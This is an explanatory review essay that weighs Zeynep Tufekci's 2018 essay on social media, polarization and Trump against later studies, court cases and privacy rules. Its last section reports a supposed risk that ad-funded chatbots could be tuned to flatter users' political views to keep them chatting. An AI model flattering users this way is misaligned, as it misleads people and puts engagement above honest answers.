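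Early research mostly supported Tufekci's view. In their *Systematic review* (2022) of work on YouTube's recommendations, Yesilada and Lewandowsky found that six of seven studies of paths to extremist content implicated the recommendation system. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, training 100,000 automated accounts on political videos and having them follow the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average congenial video for the most right-wing accounts moved only from 0.77 to 0.79.

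Conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels never supplied more than 2.5 percent of recommendations, yet over 32 percent of the accounts encountered at least one because the trails were long. A 2 percent chance at each of 20 steps adds up to about one chance in three. Over three steps, the chance is only about 6 percent, so the joke was an exaggeration, at least for the system Haroon and colleagues tested.

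Because automated accounts have no opinions to change, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a copy of YouTube, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four suggestions. For some participants, two of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, and for others three did. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but almost never changed their opinions, with exceptions of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than videos that did not.

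These results are strong evidence against the idea that an evening of recommendations radicalizes ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of viewing, about a small number of susceptible people, or about YouTube in 2018, before it changed its recommendations in 2019. Liu and colleagues acknowledged all three limits.

### Advertising, Twitter and Trump

Tufekci saw danger in Facebook's look-alike audiences. A campaign uploads a list of people, such as its donors, and Facebook looks for other users with similar data. The campaign can then advertise to a far larger group without knowing what its members have in common. This was a more powerful form of the microtargeting she had warned about in 2012. She wrote that Trump's campaign tested messages on hundreds of thousands of people and sent out the ones that worked best, with help from Facebook employees placed inside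 the campaign. Facebook offered the same help to Hillary Clinton's campaign, which made much less use of it.

No experiment measured what those ads did in 2016. The nearest evidence is *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in 2020. They removed political ads from some of these users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. Facebook users who kept the ads saw about 23 a week, a fifth of them aimed at look-alike audiences. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, polarization, donations or opinions of Trump.

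One reason may be that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads people saw, 46 percent were requests for donations and 26 percent were attempts at persuasion. But the experiment could not rule out an effect as large as about 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, which would matter to a campaign. An earlier study had estimated only about six for television ads. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three decisive states, and voters may have been easier to persuade then than after four years of his presidency.

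Tufekci also thought that Twitter suited Trump, a former reality television star who was good at inventing insulting nicknames. Yet Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, concluded that he won fewer votes because of Twitter. Heavy users tend to live in young, urban places, so comparing counties with many and few Twitter users would prove little. The researchers instead used an accident of the company's history, which they described in VoxEU's *How Twitter affected 2016 presidential election*. Twitter advertised at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and its growth rate quadrupled. Counties whose residents had attended the festival gained early users, who attracted their neighbors.

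Those counties had not voted unusually before Twitter existed, but the extra users lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020. The researchers think this happened because Twitter's users leaned liberal and their tweets put moderate voters off Trump.

This is good evidence against the belief that reading Twitter made people vote for Trump. But it does not test the influence Tufekci emphasized, which was through journalists. When Trump's tweets led the television news, they reached counties with few Twitter users as well as those with many, and comparing counties cannot detect an effect they all shared.

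### Fans in a stadium

Tufekci argued that people probably meet more varied opinions online than offline, but they meet them as football fans hear the other team's supporters, from the middle of their own crowd, and win approval by yelling back. She therefore disagreed with the many critics who by 2018 blamed polarization on echo chambers, where people meet only views like their own, and on filter bubbles, which are echo chambers created by algorithms. She thought people were in an echo chamber socially, but not in the information they encountered.

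Her claim about variety is half right. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) found that Americans' online news audiences were less divided by politics than their circles of neighbors, coworkers and relatives, but more divided than the audiences of most offline news. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political material in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 percent in their algorithmic ones. The algorithm increased Democrats' exposure to the other side, which was low mainly because of the accounts they had chosen to follow.

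In another of the 2020 Meta experiments, with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third. Political attitudes did not change. Andrew Guess discussed this result in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

Two other experiments suggest that how people encounter opposing views matters more than how often. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that retweeted politicians and commentators from the opposing camp. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and those who did came to dislike the other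 party a little less. This contrast resembles the one Tufekci draws between hearing the rival fans and reading a newspaper alone, although the two studies also differed in platform and method.

Users also seem to enjoy seeing their own side attack the other. When Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, it contained fewer attacks on that person's own side but about as many on the other. Together with the effect of hostile posts in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, this is decent support for the stadium comparison. None of these researchers tested the comparison directly by showing people the same opposing article with and without their friends' jeering comments.

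### Do fact-checks convince anyone?

Fact-checks do change beliefs, contrary to Tufekci's conclusion from the stadium comparison that fact-checking projects, though valuable, "don't convince people" because "Belonging is stronger than facts." Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants read a false claim, some read the claim and then a fact-check, and others read neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the falsehoods by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Reading the false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

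It holds up much better as a statement about loyalty. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans corrections of claims Trump had made in his convention speech and a debate. They reported in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) that even his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but opinions of him did not measurably change. A voter can accept that a candidate has the crime figures wrong and still think he is on her side.

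People in these experiments read the corrections because researchers put them on the screen. On a platform, a correction competes for attention with everything else and often comes too late. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write. According to Rizoiu, these notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they typically appear after a post has gone viral.

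## What was the essay's place in the backlash against technology companies, and what came of its proposals?

Tufekci's essay appeared in 2018, when criticism of technology companies had become common enough that Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted "techlash" for word of the year. In this sense, the word goes back to a November 2013 article in The Economist by Adrian Wooldridge, who predicted that the technology elite would "join bankers and oilmen in public demonology" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2020). In *techlash*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2019) pointed out a use from 2000, but there the word meant a dislike of everything digital.

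The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke on 17 March 2018, five months before the essay. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan had persuaded about 270,000 people to install a Facebook app with a personality quiz. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on as many as 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's campaign. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions from Senate and House committees on 10 and 11 April. He replied "Senator, we run ads" when a senator asked how Facebook could keep going without charging its users.

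Tufekci doesn't mention Cambridge Analytica, and attributes the Trump campaign's success on Facebook to its skillful use of the company's ordinary advertising tools. Facebook could answer the scandal by saying that Kogan had broken its rules and that it had since stopped apps from collecting friends' data. It couldn't defend look-alike audiences that way, because it sold them openly to any advertiser. Later evidence also supported Tufekci's emphasis on ordinary tools. Britain's Information Commissioner, who investigated Cambridge Analytica, reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used familiar methods and widely available technology.

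By 2019 both major American parties had joined the backlash against technology companies. Republicans accused the platforms of political bias, and Democratic presidential candidates wanted to break them up, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

### What early readers took from the essay

Readers who recommended the essay in its first weeks admired different parts of it. Boing Boing's *From Tahrir to Trump* called it "the best overview" of why the internet had become so hospitable to authoritarians and racists, and reprinted four paragraphs on war, the financial crisis and inequality. The post also made two claims that Tufekci had not. It said that authoritarians had learned to use the platforms' moderation rules to banish their opponents, and it blamed billionaires for unleashing the chaos to protect their wealth.

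The Illusion of More's *Zeynep Tufekci on how the idealism of social media went wrong* called the essay a "must-read" because Tufekci treated social media as something that worsened older social and economic ills. Hill (2018), in *How digital technologies went from instruments for spreading democracy to weapons*, left those ills out. Writing to delegates of the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, he quoted her passages on monopoly, microtargeting and data collection but stopped just before she turns to war and inequality. Tufekci ended her essay by writing that the responsibility is "on us", but Hill told the delegates that the internet had become a threat through the conduct of governments and companies, "not because we chose to allow that".

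All three were sympathetic readers, but none connects the essay to a law or a change at a platform. Tufekci was not the only writer who refused to choose between enthusiasm and gloom. That March, Doctorow (2018) had welcomed the techlash in *Let's Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech* while calling the choice between starry-eyed idealist and naysayer "a false binary".

### The spark and the kindling

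Tufekci put more of the blame on other causes than many critics of the platforms did. She did not want the old gatekeepers back, since they had blocked truth and dissent as well as misinformation. In the MIT Technology Review essay, she wrote that digital connectivity provided the spark but "the kindling was already everywhere." She listed harms that Russia and the platforms had not caused: a mishandled war in the Middle East, the 2008 financial collapse, tax havens, stagnant wages, and former politicians working as lobbyists. Almost nobody responsible for the war or the collapse had been held accountable.

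If she is right, the same technology should do more damage in some societies than in others. It is less clear that its heaviest users should change most, although critics of social media often assume so. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested that assumption in a 2017 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They combined eight measures of political polarization from American election surveys and compared age groups. Polarization had grown more among people over 65 than among people under 40, who used the internet and social media far more.

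This makes it hard to blame polarization mainly on people's own time online. Platforms could still be partly responsible, because an older person who never opens Twitter may watch television news about what Trump tweeted. The data also end in 2016. In a later paper, the same economists compared 12 wealthy countries over about four decades. Affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six. Internet use grew in all 12, so something else must explain why they diverged, as Tufekci's comparison would predict.

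In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya followed the spread of mobile internet through 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, using surveys of about 840,000 people. Approval of governments fell as coverage arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. Corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore companies' records, raised perceptions of government corruption more in regions with coverage than in those without. In Europe, populist opposition parties gained votes as 3G spread, but other opposition parties did not.

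These findings fit Tufekci's argument well, since she counted tax havens and unpunished elites among the underlying grievances. They also complicate it, because she feared that the platforms destroyed trust by spreading falsehood, but here people lost trust partly because they learned about real misconduct.

In a 2023 review in Nature Human Behaviour, Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues examined 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Studies of autocracies and new democracies often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information, while those of established democracies more often linked it to populism, polarization and falling trust. Tufekci's title draws a similar contrast, but she described a change over time, whereas the review found a difference between places. Most of the studies are correlational, but the benefits they found under autocracy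 suggest that rulers have not taken over the tools as completely as Tufekci's phrase "power always learns" implies.

### The collapse of local news

The collapse of local newspapers fits both sides of Tufekci's comparison. It was a result of digital technology, since she wrote that the internet had almost completely broken them. It also became kindling, because their absence left readers more open to misinformation and officials less afraid of investigation.

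Newspapers have continued to close. Northwestern University's Medill School found about 5,400 left in the United States in its latest count, reported in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). There were nearly 9,000 in 2004, so the net loss is about 3,600, or 40 percent. Another 170 closed between July 2025 and August 2026, and 238 counties now have no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. The researchers identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), far too few to make up for the closures.

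Platforms that sell attention are only part of the cause of newspapers' decline. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent in the past year, and many owners retire without finding a buyer. Much of the early damage came from Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads with no algorithm for stoking outrage. Djourelova, Durante and Martin studied its arrival in different American counties between 1995 and 2009. Newspapers that had relied heavily on classified ads cut more of their staff, especially editors who covered politics, and published less political news. Voters in those places then became more likely to vote along party lines, and ideologically extreme candidates did better.

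This is good evidence for Tufekci's view that losing local news harms politics. It also means that the internet could contribute to polarization without the ranking she blamed. Her further claim, that local corruption "trickles up" into a global wave, has much less support. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter found in 2022 that companies' penalties for breaking the law rose by about 15 percent at facilities near a newspaper that had closed, but misconduct by local businesses is weak evidence for a worldwide political crisis.

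### Two objections

Benkler, Faris and Roberts published *Network Propaganda* two months after the essay. They analyzed links and shares among millions of American political stories from the years around the 2016 election and found two very different media systems. Readers in the center and on the left relied on outlets that corrected one another's mistakes. On the right, Fox News, Breitbart and talk radio formed a largely separate network. Outlets and politicians in that network gained by repeating claims that pleased their audience and lost by correcting them.

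Facebook and Google offered the left and the right the same algorithms and advertising tools. If those were the main reason falsehoods spread, they should have spread about equally on both sides. Benkler and colleagues therefore considered partisan media the main cause, and traced the right's media network to talk radio in the late 1980s and Fox News in 1996, before Facebook existed.

Experimental evidence supports giving cable television this much weight. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and local cable systems had given Fox News different numbers. Martin and Yurukoglu used this variation to estimate in 2017 that an extra two and a half minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers induced to watch. Experiments with social media feeds have rarely found effects on voting.

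Tufekci can answer part of this. She wrote that domestic actors spread far more misinformation than the Russians did, and the left's relative resistance to misinformation fits her claim that gatekeepers such as newspapers had kept falsehood out. But her list of kindling includes no partisan broadcasters, and she never mentions Fox News, which is a serious gap in an essay about how Trump came to power. Fox was a gatekeeper that the internet had not weakened, and it fits neither of the groups she contrasts.

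In *Bad News*, a 2021 article for Harper's Magazine, Joseph Bernstein complained that critics of disinformation had believed the platforms' sales pitch. Facebook tells advertisers that it can find the right people and change what they do. A critic who says that Facebook ads swung an election is making the same claim. Bernstein thought such criticism flattered the company and diverted attention from people's reasons for voting as they did.

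Parts of the essay are open to this charge. Tufekci described campaigns learning to "push just the right buttons, person by person", and she wrote that after 2016 the "grave harm" of look-alike audiences would become obvious. The 2020 experiment that removed political ads from people's feeds found no detectable effect on their opinions of Trump, which supports Bernstein's view. His charge applies less to the rest of her case. A company can profit from outrage, and people can object to being tracked by advertisers, whether or not the ads persuade anyone. She also agreed with him that grievances unrelated to technology were important.

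### Antitrust

Tufekci wanted to reverse the weak antitrust policy that had let Facebook buy its potential rivals Instagram and WhatsApp. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried in 2020, when it sued Facebook over those purchases. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in November 2025 after a trial, ruling that the company, now called Meta, was not a monopoly. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking an appeals court to revive the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

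The case depends on which companies Meta competes with. The FTC describes a market for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta has few rivals. Meta replies that friends now supply less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Algorithms fill most of the rest with posts from strangers and businesses, so Meta says it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Meta's legal defense now rests in part on the move from friends to algorithmic gatekeepers that troubled Tufekci.

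The government did better against Google, but it didn't get a breakup there either. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in the technology that places ads on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for space, and the software that publishers use to offer that space. She refused on 2 September 2026. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) noted that Google had avoided a breakup for the second time in a year, since another judge had declined to make it sell the Chrome browser after finding a monopoly in search.

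Brinkema ordered Google to let rival exchanges work with its publisher software on the same terms as its own exchange, and to share real-time data with them. The order lasts six years, not the 15 the government wanted (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*). The Department of Justice (2026) called the relief substantial but left room for an appeal. The European Commission has taken a harder view of the same conduct, saying that only a sale of part of the business would fix it (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). In the search case, both sides have appealed and asked to argue as early as 9 December.

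US agencies have lost all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. Even a win might not have helped much with the problems Tufekci described, because she warned that a breakup without new rules could produce many smaller companies using the same methods of surveillance and targeting. TikTok has since given Facebook more competition, but surveillance and targeting of users have not decreased. The Google order may improve prices for publishers, but sharing auction data among more companies does not reduce the collection of personal data.

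### Data collection and targeted advertising

Tufekci wrote that mass digital surveillance "should simply end in its current form," but it hasn't. Three months before the essay, the European Union had begun to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Tufekci argued in the essay that clicking "agree" on vague terms isn't informed consent. She repeated the criticism in a June 2026 lecture, and Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) reports that she criticized the GDPR for reducing a public crisis to individual choices. One person who refuses tracking does little to protect a democracy if nearly everyone else accepts it.

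The US Congress considered comprehensive privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither. About twenty states have passed their own laws, most of which allow targeted advertising unless people opt out. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new privacy controls, but the settlement did not require it to change its business model. Meta and the FTC are now disputing who oversees that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Apple introduced one of the sharpest limits on tracking in the United States in 2021, when it began making iPhone apps ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

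Tufekci's alternative to tracking was to attach ads to content. A diving forum could show ads for scuba gear to everyone who visits, without tracking them. This kind of advertising never disappeared, but people disagree about how much money it makes. Johnson, Shriver and Du found in 2020 that an ad shown to an American who had opted out of tracking brought in about half as much as one shown to a comparable person who had not. But after the Dutch public broadcaster NPO gave up tracking that year, its digital advertising income rose by more than half in the first two months.

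The results need not conflict. When only a few people opt out of tracking, advertisers can skip them and spend their money on everyone else. NPO offered no tracked visitors, so an advertiser who wanted its audience had to buy ads tied to its programs. A general ban would also remove the option of buying ads aimed at tracked visitors, so the American figure is a poor guide to what publishers would lose. But a broadcaster can sell ads tied to well-known programs more easily than Facebook can sell ads tied to a feed of personal photographs and arguments. Under pressure from European regulators, Meta has offered EU users ads that rely on a smaller amount of personal data, though it still uses details such as age and location.

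Tufekci's mildest proposal has come closest to success. She wrote that it was "probably better" if politicians could not target people so easily. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political ads to be labelled with who paid for them and whether they were targeted. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent to its use for political ads. They may not profile people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion. The labels also provide much of the transparency she asked for in 2012.

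Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in response. That ended microtargeted political ads on their services, but it also ended untargeted ones, which new parties may need more than famous politicians do. Ranking algorithms still determine who sees unpaid political posts. In the United States, Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill that would have extended broadcast-style disclosure rules to online political ads. Google voluntarily limited targeting of US election ads to age, gender and location in 2019, but Congress has not required other companies to do the same.

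### Advertising in chatbots

Tufekci has since applied her argument to artificial intelligence. In December 2025, at the large AI research conference NeurIPS, she recalled how the Obama White House and Silicon Valley had assumed in 2012 that Democrats would always be better at using the new tools, according to notes by an attendee, Yin, in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*. According to the notes, she also expected AI companies to need more money than coding tools could earn and to turn to advertising. Their chatbots would then have to keep people engaged and trusting while answering questions about immigration and politics. She thought the effects could be far worse than those of social media.

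OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT the next month and was showing them to users of the free version by February 2026. Brady and Finkel write in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at an annual rate of more than $100 million. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel fear that a company that needs people to keep chatting will gradually design its chatbot to flatter their political opinions. They offer no evidence that this has happened yet, and they acknowledge experiments in which chatbots designed to challenge conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in those theories.
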